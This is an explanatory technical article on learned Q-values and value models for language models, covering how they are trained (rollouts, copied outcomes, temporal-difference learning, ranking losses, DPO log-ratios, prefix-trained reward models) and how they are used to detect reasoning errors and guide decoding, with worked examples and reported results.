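# Using learned Q-values to detect generation errors and steer language model decoding

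## What a Q-value says about an unfinished text

A Q-value is a number that predicts how well a process will end if a particular action comes next. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn reward. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text and the reward is a score for the finished answer, so a Q-value estimates that score before the answer is finished. Researchers can use a drop in these estimates to find where an answer goes wrong. They can also compare the estimates for possible continuations to steer the model towards a better one without changing its weights.

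### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt and the text written so far make up the prefix. The model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding method then picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer prefix until the method picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The base model is the model whose text researchers want to score or steer.

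Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), it works well for translation and summarisation but tends to produce awkward, repetitive sentences in stories and dialogue. Sampling draws the next token at random from the model's probability distribution, often after excluding the least probable tokens. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the ones with the highest total probability.

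Two other methods work on complete answers. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one that a separate scorer rates highest. Majority voting also samples N answers but returns the most frequent final result, which suits problems with a short answer such as a number. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) explains that a question has many wrong answers but usually very few right ones, so correct solutions are more likely to agree. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, drew eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven benchmarks. Majority voting got 66.2% right on average, while at least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems. A scorer choosing among the same eight solutions could therefore beat the vote by at most 8.5 points.

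Beam search can also work on steps, which are units of text larger than a token, such as one line of a solution. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the base model proposes several continuations of each partial solution, a separate model scores them by predicted quality, and only the best are kept for the next round. Token-level beam search instead ranks by probability alone. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) includes the token-level version as a baseline and calls it the weaker choice for step-by-step reasoning.

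The most probable next token can lead to worse text than a less probable one. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the task is to continue a gloomy sentence cheerfully: "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." The model's most probable next token was "bad", and the text that followed stayed negative. A search that used predictions of the final reward picked "person", and the text ended positively.

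### Text as a series of decisions

Researchers define such predictions exactly by treating writing as a decision process. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prefix, the action as the next token, and the policy (the rule that selects actions) as the language model itself. Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so the only randomness is in the selection of tokens. The reward is zero at every token except the last, when a reward function scores the complete answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scheme, but each action is a whole line of a solution, and the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

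Write s for the prefix, a for the next token or step, and R for the final reward. Three quantities follow.

- Value: V(s) = the expected R when the base model writes everything after s.
- Q-value: Q(s, a) = the expected R when a comes next and the base model writes everything after that.
- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability π(a | s) that the base model gives to each continuation:

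V(s) = Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a), summed over all a.

If the reward can only be 1 or 0, the expected reward is the probability of success. Suppose a base model is partway through a math problem and has three possible next steps.

| Next step | Base probability | Chance of success (Q-value) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.14 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.54 |

The value of the prefix is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the model takes the most probable step, A, its chance of success falls from 36% to 20%. Sampling eight completions from this prefix would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.64⁸, about 97%, but a scorer would still have to recognise the good one. With accurate Q-values, the decoder would pick C and have a 90% chance of success with a single completion. Accurate Q-values are hard to get in practice because they can't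 be read directly from the base model's probabilities.

The advantages, weighted by the base model's probabilities, sum to zero: −0.096 + 0.042 + 0.054 = 0. The value therefore stays the same on average as the base model writes, which makes it a martingale. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* to limit how often a monitor interferes with text that would have ended well. The property holds for exact values, but they point out that a learned estimate can drift because of its own errors. A falling score may then reflect the estimator more than the text.

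#### When a Q-value is just the next value

In general, a Q-value equals the immediate reward for the action plus the value of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor if later rewards count for less. In the process above, the immediate reward is zero before the end and there is no discount. What remains is

Q(s, a) = V(s followed by a).

The Q-value of a step is the value of the prefix with that step appended, except that the Q-value of the end token is the reward itself. A network that scores prefixes can therefore supply Q-values for comparing candidate steps, by scoring the prefix with each candidate appended. It also follows that the advantage of a step is the change in value from one prefix to the next, so the advantages along a finished text add up to its final reward minus the value of the prompt.

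The identity fails under some common training schemes, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a language model together with a network that predicts values. As Liu and colleagues explain, PPO applies a small penalty at each token for diverging from the original model, and it may discount later rewards. Their search therefore tracks Q-values separately, adding each token's penalty to the discounted value of what follows.

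Ranking candidates by Q-value and by advantage gives the same order when they share a prefix, because the same V(s) is subtracted from each Q-value. The orders can differ when the candidates extend different prefixes. Setlur and colleagues describe a beam with two partial solutions, one more promising than the other. A step from the promising one lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the other raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by Q-value keeps the harmful step, because the text before it was more promising, and drops the helpful one. If the search has to stop soon, it is better to keep the candidate with the higher chance of success, but if there is room to explore, the step that made progress may lead further.

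### The value depends on who writes the rest

The value of 0.36 applies only to the base model, and the same unfinished text can have other values under other writers. If a writer never takes step A, picks B or C in the base model's proportions of three to one, and then lets the base model finish the text, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. An optimal writer has a value of at least 0.9, because it could take C and leave the rest to the base model. A purely greedy writer produces exactly one text from any prefix, so with a right-or-wrong reward its value is either 0 or 1.

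Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate symbol for the value under any other writer. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep updating their value estimates with recent text, because the value of the same prefix may change when training changes the model that writes the continuations.

A very strong writer can make the score less informative. Setlur and colleagues consider a step that only restates the question. A capable model can solve the problem both before and after this step, so the advantage is zero. If the model can also recover from a wrong step, good and bad steps both score 0.0. A very weak writer is also uninformative because it fails after any step. They found that the most helpful scores came from a writer that succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones, and that this writer can be weaker than the model it helps.

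Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, aim to estimate the optimal writer's Q-values instead. They assume that such a writer usually follows a correct step with another correct one, and that it reaches the right answer more easily from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. Under those assumptions, they prove that Q-values rise as correct steps accumulate and fall as wrong ones do, with a wide gap between the two groups. (They express the chance of success as log-odds, which would turn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 into roughly −1.4, 0 and 2.2 without changing their order.) No such guarantee holds for the base model's Q-values. Step A might be correct algebra and still have a low Q-value because it begins a long calculation in which the base model usually makes a mistake.

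Guided decoding uses a separate score to change which tokens or steps the model writes. A base-model Q-value estimates the result if guidance stops after the next choice. If guidance continues, the expected result is usually better than that estimate. The best next step may also be different, because with guidance the model could get through the long calculation after A that it fails on its own.

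### Correct, successful or preferred

People often use a single score to judge whether a step is correct, whether the answer will succeed, and whether readers will like it. The names of the models add to the confusion. An outcome reward model scores a complete answer once and a process reward model scores every step, but neither name specifies what the score means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for instance, uses "process reward model" for a model that judges whether each step is correct, and notes that others use the term for a model that predicts eventual success.

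Correctness concerns the text already written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual labels as −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one, and notes that they do not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. A solver can write a page of true statements without getting closer to the answer. The main criticism of correctness scores in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) is that they assess the steps taken but offer little guidance about the ones to come.

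With a right-or-wrong reward, a Q-value estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. That answer can be correct even when the steps before it are wrong. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. In one, a solver finds x = −5 when the true solution is 5, but still answers correctly because the question asks only for |x|. In the other, a solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets the correct answer, 1/4.

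How often a correct answer rests on flawed reasoning depends heavily on the model and the test. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These rates depend on a quality-score cut-off of 0.8 and would change with a different one. Mang and colleagues tested larger models from 2025 on 32 questions that a small model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning. The share of false positives, meaning correct answers with unsound derivations, was 13.8% for GPT-5, 29.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48% for o4-mini. The questions were deliberately chosen to elicit false positives, so the rates on ordinary problems could be much lower.

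The opposite error is to judge a single step by an outcome score. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls outcome scores overly pessimistic about intermediate steps, because a later mistake can ruin an answer whose early steps were sound.

How to combine the scores of individual steps also depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to multiply them, or take the lowest, when each is the probability that a particular step is correct. When each is the chance of eventual success, only the last score should be used, because it already accounts for everything before it. For example, a solution's chances of success might be 0.36, 0.9 and 1.0 after successive steps. The last score correctly marks the finished answer as successful, while the product, 0.32, penalises it for the low early score.

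*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward models that learn from human preferences from automatic checks, such as matching a reference answer or running a program's tests. A value model can predict either kind of reward from a partial text, but the predictions mean different things. With an automatic check, a prediction of 0.36 is a chance of passing. Preference training typically widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Adding the same constant to every score wouldn't change that gap, so an expected preference score of 0.36 can't be read as a probability. A high preference score also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since readers may favour a clear and courteous answer that contains a wrong number.

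### Measuring whether a score separates good from bad

A detector should score good items above bad ones, whatever the score means. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good item outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

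Even exact Q-values can have an AUROC well below 1. Suppose the base model writes many answers from the prefix in the running example, and each answer's score is the Q-value of its first step. Of every 100 answers, 36 succeed (12 through A, 15 through B and 9 through C) and 64 fail (48 through A, 15 through B and 1 through C), which gives an AUROC of 0.73. No other score based on that first step alone could do better, because the outcome still depends on text that the model has yet to write. The maximum AUROC is therefore lower for an early warning than for a check of the finished answer, and comparisons between detectors need to account for how much of the text each one has seen.

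Acting on a score also requires a cut-off, which AUROC does not provide. In the example, a cut-off of 0.3 flags every answer that begins with A. This catches 48 of the 64 failures (75%) but also wrongly flags 12 of the 36 successes. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when errors are rare. If one step in a hundred is wrong, and a detector catches 80% of wrong steps but also flags 5% of sound ones, only about one in seven flags will be correct.

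## Choosing how to learn the scores

A value model is usually a language model with one small layer added on top. At each position, the language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and the added layer turns it into a single score. Most projects share this design but train the score towards different targets, because nobody can look up the true value of a prefix. The choice of target determines what the score means and the resources needed to produce the training data.

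### Sampling completions from each prefix

The most direct method follows the definition of a value. Researchers have the base model complete a prefix several times, check the final answers, and use the share of correct ones as the prefix's label. Each sampled completion is called a rollout.

The prefix in the running example has a true value of 0.36. If three of eight rollouts succeed, its label is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard error of a label from n rollouts is √(V(1 − V)/n), which here is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 8), or about 0.17. This label happens to be close to the true value, but 0.25 and 0.5 would have been nearly as likely. Based on the eight results alone, the 95% confidence interval for the value runs from about 0.14 to 0.69. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 92 rollouts.

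The noise also affects comparisons between steps. With eight rollouts each, a step with a true Q-value of 0.2 would score at least as high as one with a true Q-value of 0.5 about 15% of the time. A network can still learn from such labels, since they are right on average and their errors partly cancel over many similar prefixes.

Many math projects turn the share of successful rollouts into a yes-or-no label. According to Li and Li, a step in Math-Shepherd, a 2023 training set, counts as correct if at least one rollout from it reaches the right answer, and every step after the first incorrect one counts as incorrect. With eight rollouts, a prefix with a 20% chance of success would get a positive label 83% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would practically always get one. The label mostly shows whether the model can still reach the answer at all. It is an unreliable measure of correctness,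 because a wrong step can get a positive label when just one rollout happens to reach the right answer.

Rollouts take a lot of computation. For a solution with ten steps of 30 tokens each, sampling eight rollouts after each of the first nine steps takes about 10,800 tokens, 36 times the length of the solution. Sampling eight after every token takes about 359,000, because the total then grows with the square of the solution's length, as *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out. A binary search for the first error can reduce this computation. It tests the middle of the solution, then moves to the later half if a rollout succeeds and to the earlier half if none does.

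A score trained on the full shares reflects the chances of the model that wrote the rollouts, so it will overstate the base model's chances if a stronger model wrote them.

### Copying the final outcome to every prefix

A finished solution is already one rollout from each of its prefixes. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this to avoid extra sampling. They drew several solutions to each training question from the base model, labeled each solution 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not, and copied that label to every step. They then trained a network to predict these labels by minimizing squared error.

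The labels look crude, because a perfectly good step gets a 0 if the model blunders later. They work because squared error rewards predicting the average. Suppose that the outcome R is 1 with probability V(s) and 0 otherwise, and the network predicts v. The expected squared error is

E[(v − R)²] = V(s)(1 − V(s)) + (v − V(s))².

The first term is noise in the outcome, which no prediction can change. The second is zero only when v = V(s). If 36 of 100 solutions that begin with the running example's prefix succeed, a constant prediction of 0.36 gives a total squared error of 23.0, against 25 for 0.5, 36 for 0 and 64 for 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, is also lowest at 0.36. Absolute error would not work, because it is lowest at the median outcome, which is 0 whenever most solutions fail.

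The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit it. A long prefix rarely occurs twice, so it usually has only one training label, a 0 or a 1, and the network's estimate must also rely on the labels of similar texts. The argument also assumes that the training solutions come from the same model that will generate the rest of the text, which is one reason to retrain on guided text.

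Yu and colleagues used their value model to choose among candidate steps. In the Game of 24, where the solver must combine four numbers to make 24, this raised the success rate to 78.7% with 20 candidates per step, compared with 11% for greedy decoding and 11.7% for a majority vote over 100 solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 84.7% with 100 candidates per step. These results date from 2023, when GPT-4 could already reach 97% on GSM8K by running code and checking its own work, so they are more useful as evidence about the scorer than as a measure of what models can now solve.

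#### Averaging over shared beginnings

Lee and colleagues averaged the outcomes before training, labeling each token with the share of correct answers among all sampled solutions that are identical up to that token. Suppose three solutions to a problem start with the same words and only one is correct. Every token in the shared opening gets 1/3. One wrong solution then branches off, and its remaining tokens get 0. The other two stay identical for a while, and those shared tokens get 1/2. After they split, the wrong solution's tokens get 0 and the correct one's get 1. The method needs no rollouts beyond the original samples.

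With squared error, this averaging doesn't change the ideal prediction, because for any given prefix the losses from copied and averaged labels differ only by a constant. Averaging may still make training steadier, because networks learn from small batches, and a constant label of 1/3 makes the updates vary less than a mixture of zeros and ones does.

Using averaged labels instead of copied ones produced a small measured improvement in accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared the predictions with reference values computed by the same averaging rule from 256 solutions per GSM8K problem. The root mean squared error fell from 0.281 to 0.258 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.247 to 0.241 for a version fine-tuned on math. Part of the remaining error is noise in the reference values, which are close to raw zeros and ones late in a solution, where few samples still overlap.

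The comparison with a process reward model trained on rollout labels was clearer. The token-level model's rate of wrongly rejecting correct solutions was 8 to 14 percentage points lower, while its rate of wrongly accepting incorrect ones was within a point of the other model's. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the step labels. If a step contains a sound plan but has an error in its last few tokens, a step label of 0 marks the whole step as wrong, whereas token labels can stay positive until the error. A search guided by step-level scores may therefore discard a promising partial solution.

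### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning sets the target for each prefix to the immediate reward plus the network's own prediction for the next prefix, rather than the final outcome. The reward is known only at the end of the text, and repeated updates carry that information back to earlier prefixes. If the network averages over continuations, it should learn the same values as it would from copying the final outcome to every prefix. The values differ when the method replaces the average with something closer to the maximum.

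Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, did this with a fixed collection of existing text and rewards. Their network predicts both V and Q at every token, and two updates alternate in effect:

- Q(s, a) moves towards the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next prefix.
- V(s) moves towards an upper expectile of Q(s, a) over the tokens that occur in the data.

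An expectile is an average that can weight values above it differently from values below it. The loss multiplies the squared difference between Q and V by τ when Q is above V, and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary mean. In the running example, where the Q-values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, V would be 0.36 at τ = 0.5, 0.60 at τ = 0.9 and 0.85 at τ = 0.99. The 0.85 is close to 0.9, the value for a writer who takes the best step.

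Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit of learning near-maxima with a made-up set of film reviews. Reviews that begin "The movie was" are mostly positive and those that begin "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative, but the best reviews begin "The movie wasn't". A network that learns averages would steer towards "was", but one that learns near-maxima can steer towards "wasn't" to reach the best reviews.

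Maximizing over tokens is also risky, because the network may greatly overrate a token it has rarely seen. The expectile helps because it covers only tokens in the data. Snell and colleagues also added a loss term that lowers the Q-values of all other tokens relative to the one in the data. This term makes the scores safer for steering but harder to interpret, because it pulls them away from expected reward. To generate text, the method adds a multiple of Q − V to the log-probabilities of a language model fine-tuned on the same data.

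The experiments compared this method with "single-step" learning, which estimates the average outcome of the existing data and uses it to choose tokens. In one task, a program asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point for each turn in which another model can't identify it. The data already suited this task, and the two methods scored about the same (−5.21 and −5.14). When the program also lost two extra points for each yes-or-no answer, the new method scored −5.57, single-step learning −5.91, and plain fine-tuning −10.85. Extending the penalty to replies such as "I can't tell" widened the gap between the first two, which scored −6.57 and −7.63. On Reddit replies with rewards from real upvotes, the new method scored 9.83 out of 10 and single-step learning 6.23.

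The advantage therefore appears mainly when the data is poor for the task. Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It required three networks in memory, and generation required two. All were GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards. Actor-critic training, which the decoding method CriticControl uses, also trains a network to predict future reward, but it does so while a policy generates new text.

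### Ranking the steps of a solution

By 2024, most process reward models for math were classifiers that judged each step separately. Li and Li proposed the Process Q-value Model, which learns the order of the steps' scores instead. They justify this with two assumptions about the optimal writer.

The argument takes a few lines. Let c be the chance of success from a correct partial solution, w the lower chance from a wrong one, and p the probability, assumed high, that the writer's next step keeps a correct solution correct. Before that step, the chance of success is

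p × c + (1 − p) × w.

After the writer takes a correct step, the chance is c, which is (1 − p)(c − w) higher than before the step, so scores rise along correct steps. If the solution is already wrong and q is the probability that the next step repairs it, the chance before that step is q × c + (1 − q) × w. If that step is wrong too, the chance falls by q(c − w) to w, so scores fall along wrong steps.

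The same algebra explains the wide gap between correct and wrong steps. Suppose p = 0.95, c = 0.9 and w = 0.1. The prompt then has a value of 0.86. A correct first step raises it by 0.04, but a wrong one lowers it by 0.76. As the writer becomes more reliable, a correct step raises the value less and a wrong step lowers it more.

This derivation treats all correct partial solutions at the same point as equally promising, so a true but useless statement would count as progress. Li and Li checked the pattern by using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the optimal writer and sampling 32 completions after each step of 256 solutions. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and it rose as correct steps accumulated.

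#### The loss and its result

For every correct step t, the loss is

−log [ exp(Qₜ) / (Σ exp(Q) over correct steps up to t + Σ exp(Q + ζ) over wrong steps) ],

and training minimises the average over the correct steps. The loss is small when a correct step scores above the earlier correct steps and far above every wrong one. The margin ζ sets how far. At ζ = 4, each wrong step weighs e⁴, or about 55, times as much in the sum as it would without a margin. The loss ignores the order of the wrong steps, because the training data simply marks everything after the first error as wrong. A version that also ranked the wrong steps usually did worse.

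The prompt's score is fixed at 0 for every problem, easy or hard, which corresponds to a 50% chance of success on the log-odds scale. The scores can therefore rank the steps within a solution, but they aren't calibrated probabilities that can be compared across problems.

Li and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on Math-Shepherd and compared it with a cross-entropy classifier trained on the same data. Both chose among sampled solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Each solution's score was its lowest step score. The figures below are the percentages of problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

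| Writer of the solutions | Solutions per problem | Classifier | Ranking, ζ = 2 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 8 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 128 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 8 | 33.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 128 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |

The headline improvement, from 39.8% to 51.4%, is the largest in the table. It comes from choosing among 128 solutions generated by a model that got 37.4% right with a single solution. Part of the gap arises because the classifier got worse as the number of solutions grew, which suggests that larger pools contained more wrong solutions that it overrated. With eight solutions the gain was 4 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. With the margin set to ζ = 4, the headline result would have been 47.8% instead of 51.4%.

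Choosing solutions by their lowest step score may have hurt the classifier's results. Its labels depended on whether rollouts could reach the answer, and Zhang and colleagues later advised against this rule for scores that predict eventual success. The ranking result is good evidence that the loss helps select solutions under this rule, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate Q-values.

### Reading scores from a model's own probabilities

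All the methods so far train a separate output for the score. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model trained on preferences already contains such a score. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of complete answers and trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

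DPO aims for the policy that earns the most reward after a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before preference training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. For this objective, the best policy satisfies

π\*(a | s) = exp[(Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / β].

Taking logarithms gives β log π\*(a | s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). V\* is the same for every candidate token at a prefix, so the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, equal the Q-values up to scale and a constant. Comparing the trained model with the reference model removes the reference model's own preferences:

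β log [π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s followed by a) − V\*(s).

If the reward comes only at the end, an earlier token's log-ratio is the change in value, which makes it an advantage. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability rose from 10% to 30% scores 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11, and one whose probability fell from 10% to 2% scores −0.16.

Unlike the base-model Q-values in the running example, these scores assume an optimal writer and include the penalty for departing from the reference model. The equations hold only at the optimum, which real training merely approaches. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model's logits are optimal Q-values for *some* reward, but without suitable training that reward may be one nobody wants. Adding a constant to all the logits at one prefix doesn't change the probabilities, so raw logits can't be used to judge whether one prefix is more promising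 than another.

The evidence that the scores can locate errors was an illustration with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The false details stood out in the scores, while most other tokens' scores stayed about the same. They called for larger studies, since a few examples can't establish an error rate. They also tried beam search on the DPO model's probabilities. Five beams improved the win rate against reference summaries by 10–15% over one beam, but with more beams the answers became much longer and the win rate dropped.

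#### Why these scores can fail on new wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with its closest alternative. An implicit reward model scores an answer by the log-ratio above. An explicit reward model computes the score by applying an added layer to the hidden state at the end of the answer. Both were trained from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the better answer got the higher score.

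| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models depended more on exact wording. Razin and colleagues traced this to the training updates. When an explicit model learns that an answer is good, it also raises the scores of answers with similar hidden states, which tend to reflect meaning. An implicit model learns by making the answer's particular tokens more probable. Because probabilities at each position sum to one, this can make a synonym less probable and lower the score of an answer that means the same thing. In a small test with four ways of agreeing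 and four of disagreeing, both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below chance.

Another possible explanation for the implicit model's weakness was that it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but produced none, so its weakness elsewhere can't be explained just by a failure to generate correct answers.

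The implicit models did better when trained on chat data and tested on math and code, so they are not always worse. Sensitivity to wording could plausibly be a greater problem when scoring single tokens, where a harmless synonym might be mistaken for an error. The experiments didn't measure this because they scored only complete answers.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) separates scoring from text generation because the two goals conflict. Its Q-function Reward Model scores a next token given its prefix, and this score no longer has to serve as the probability of generating that token. The model still learns from preference pairs, without labels for individual tokens, and the paper shows theoretically that its scores are linearly related to the optimal Q-values.

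*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* reports gains from using these scores as rewards to train a language model with PPO. The average share of math problems solved on the first attempt was 5.85 points higher than with an outcome reward model and 4.56 points higher than with an earlier token-level reward model. Training on GSM8K also converged 12 times faster than with the outcome reward model. These results suggest that the scores carry useful information about tokens, but they do not show how well the scores would steer a model whose weights stay fixed.

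### Why a full-answer reward model cannot simply score prefixes

Explicit reward models cope better with new wording, but *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that their training does not constrain the scores they give unfinished text. The software still allows an existing model to be used this way, because the added layer can read the hidden state at any position.

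The usual preference loss for a reward model r is −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This loss depends only on the scores of complete answers, so two reward models could give the same scores to every complete answer and very different scores to every prefix, and still have the same loss. In the extreme case, a model scores every complete answer perfectly and every prefix 0. If a decoder adds this model's scores to the base model's log-probabilities, all candidates get the same bonus at every token before the last, so the scores don't affect which of those tokens are chosen.

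A real network is unlikely to behave exactly this way, because its outputs for a complete answer and a nearly complete one are usually related. But any useful score it gives a prefix is then a side effect of how it generalises. Copying the final outcome to every prefix avoids this problem because each prefix then has its own term in the loss.

Rashid and colleagues applied the same idea to preferences. They cut both answers in a pair to the same length and trained the reward model to prefer the beginning of the preferred answer. The preferred answer can have the worse opening, so some of these labels are misleading. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores still gives the probability that the answer growing from one prefix is preferred to the answer growing from the other. That probability refers to the people or models that wrote the preference data, not to the base model.

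They tested the change on Reddit summaries, using a separate reward model to grade the results. With greedy decoding, summaries guided by a full-answer reward model had an average reward of 1.57, and those guided by the prefix-trained model averaged 2.06, with standard errors of about 0.2. Sampling raised the prefix-trained model's average to 2.36. On a dialogue task with greedy decoding, both models scored −0.97. In English–German translation, the full-answer model lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, while the prefix-trained model raised it to 33.2. The translation result is only suggestive because the uncertainties are about 3.5 points.

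On the summaries, extra training on prefix examples amounting to 1.5 times the original dataset gave nearly all the benefit and took only about an hour and a half on four graphics processors. Contrastive training can also make a reward model informative before the text is complete, by shaping its hidden states as well as its output.

### What speaks for each method

| Method | Training data | Best reason to use it |
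|---|---|---|
| Rollout shares | New completions from each prefix | A direct estimate of the chance of success, with a known sampling error |
| Copied or averaged outcomes | Finished solutions from the base model | The same target at a much lower cost |
| Temporal-difference learning with expectiles | Existing text with rewards | It can improve on mediocre data without new samples |
| Ranking loss | Solutions with step labels | It selects well among sampled math solutions |
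| DPO log-ratios | Preference pairs | No further training if a DPO model and its reference already exist |
| Q-function Reward Model | Preference pairs | Token scores that do not double as generation probabilities |
| Prefix-trained reward model | Preference pairs cut to equal lengths | One scorer can serve several base models |

Copied outcomes are a sensible default for detecting errors in one model's text when a program can check the final answers. Their meaning is clear, and each new solution labels all its prefixes. Rollouts are then most useful for testing the predictions. Sampling a hundred completions from each of a few hundred prefixes would show whether predictions near 0.3 correspond to success about 30% of the time, which a developer needs to know before setting a cut-off.

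When quality is a matter of preference, automatic checks are unavailable and the choice is harder. As Rashid and colleagues note, a prefix-trained reward model can move to a new base model without retraining. A value model trained on one model's rollouts needs new rollouts for a new base model. However, the reward model's score reflects how the dataset's writers would have finished the text. A base model that writes very differently could finish a high-scoring prefix badly or a low-scoring one well.

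## A reward model whose hidden states give Q-values

Training a reward model only on complete answers doesn't constrain its scores for unfinished text. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI addressed this by training the model's hidden state at each token to resemble the states that come later in a good answer. The similarity between a token's hidden state and that of a typical good ending then serves as a Q-value. The method needs pairs of complete answers but no labels for steps or tokens.

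### Pulling hidden states towards good answers

The main experiments used math problems that a model solves by writing Python code. The training data came from Mixtral-8x7B's solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Nath and colleagues paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same problem, producing 257,584 pairs over 12,518 problems. Their reward model started as a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model already fine-tuned on such solutions, plus a linear layer that turns a hidden state into a reward.

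One part of the training is the usual preference loss on complete answers, L_R. The other part is a contrastive loss on the hidden states. For each pair of answers, it works as follows:

1. Pick two random positions in the preferred answer. The hidden state at the earlier position is the source, and the state at the later position is the positive goal.
2. Pick another random position in the preferred answer as a new source, and any position in the rejected answer as the negative goal.
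3. Compute the cosine similarity between each source and its goal. Call it f⁺ for the positive goal and f⁻ for the negative one.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contrastive loss is

L_C = −log σ(f⁺) − log(1 − σ(f⁻)),

and the total loss is L_R + 0.5 × L_C. (The paper prints L_C without the minus signs, and minimising that version would push the similarities the wrong way.) The weight of 0.5 gave the most stable training among the three values the researchers tried.

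The sources always come from preferred answers and wrong prefixes affect training only as negative goals, so no term in the loss directly measures how promising a wrong prefix is. Using wrong prefixes this way still helps because cosine similarity is symmetric, so pushing good states away from bad ones also pushes bad states away from good ones. A new token whose hidden state resembles those in rejected answers should then get a low score.

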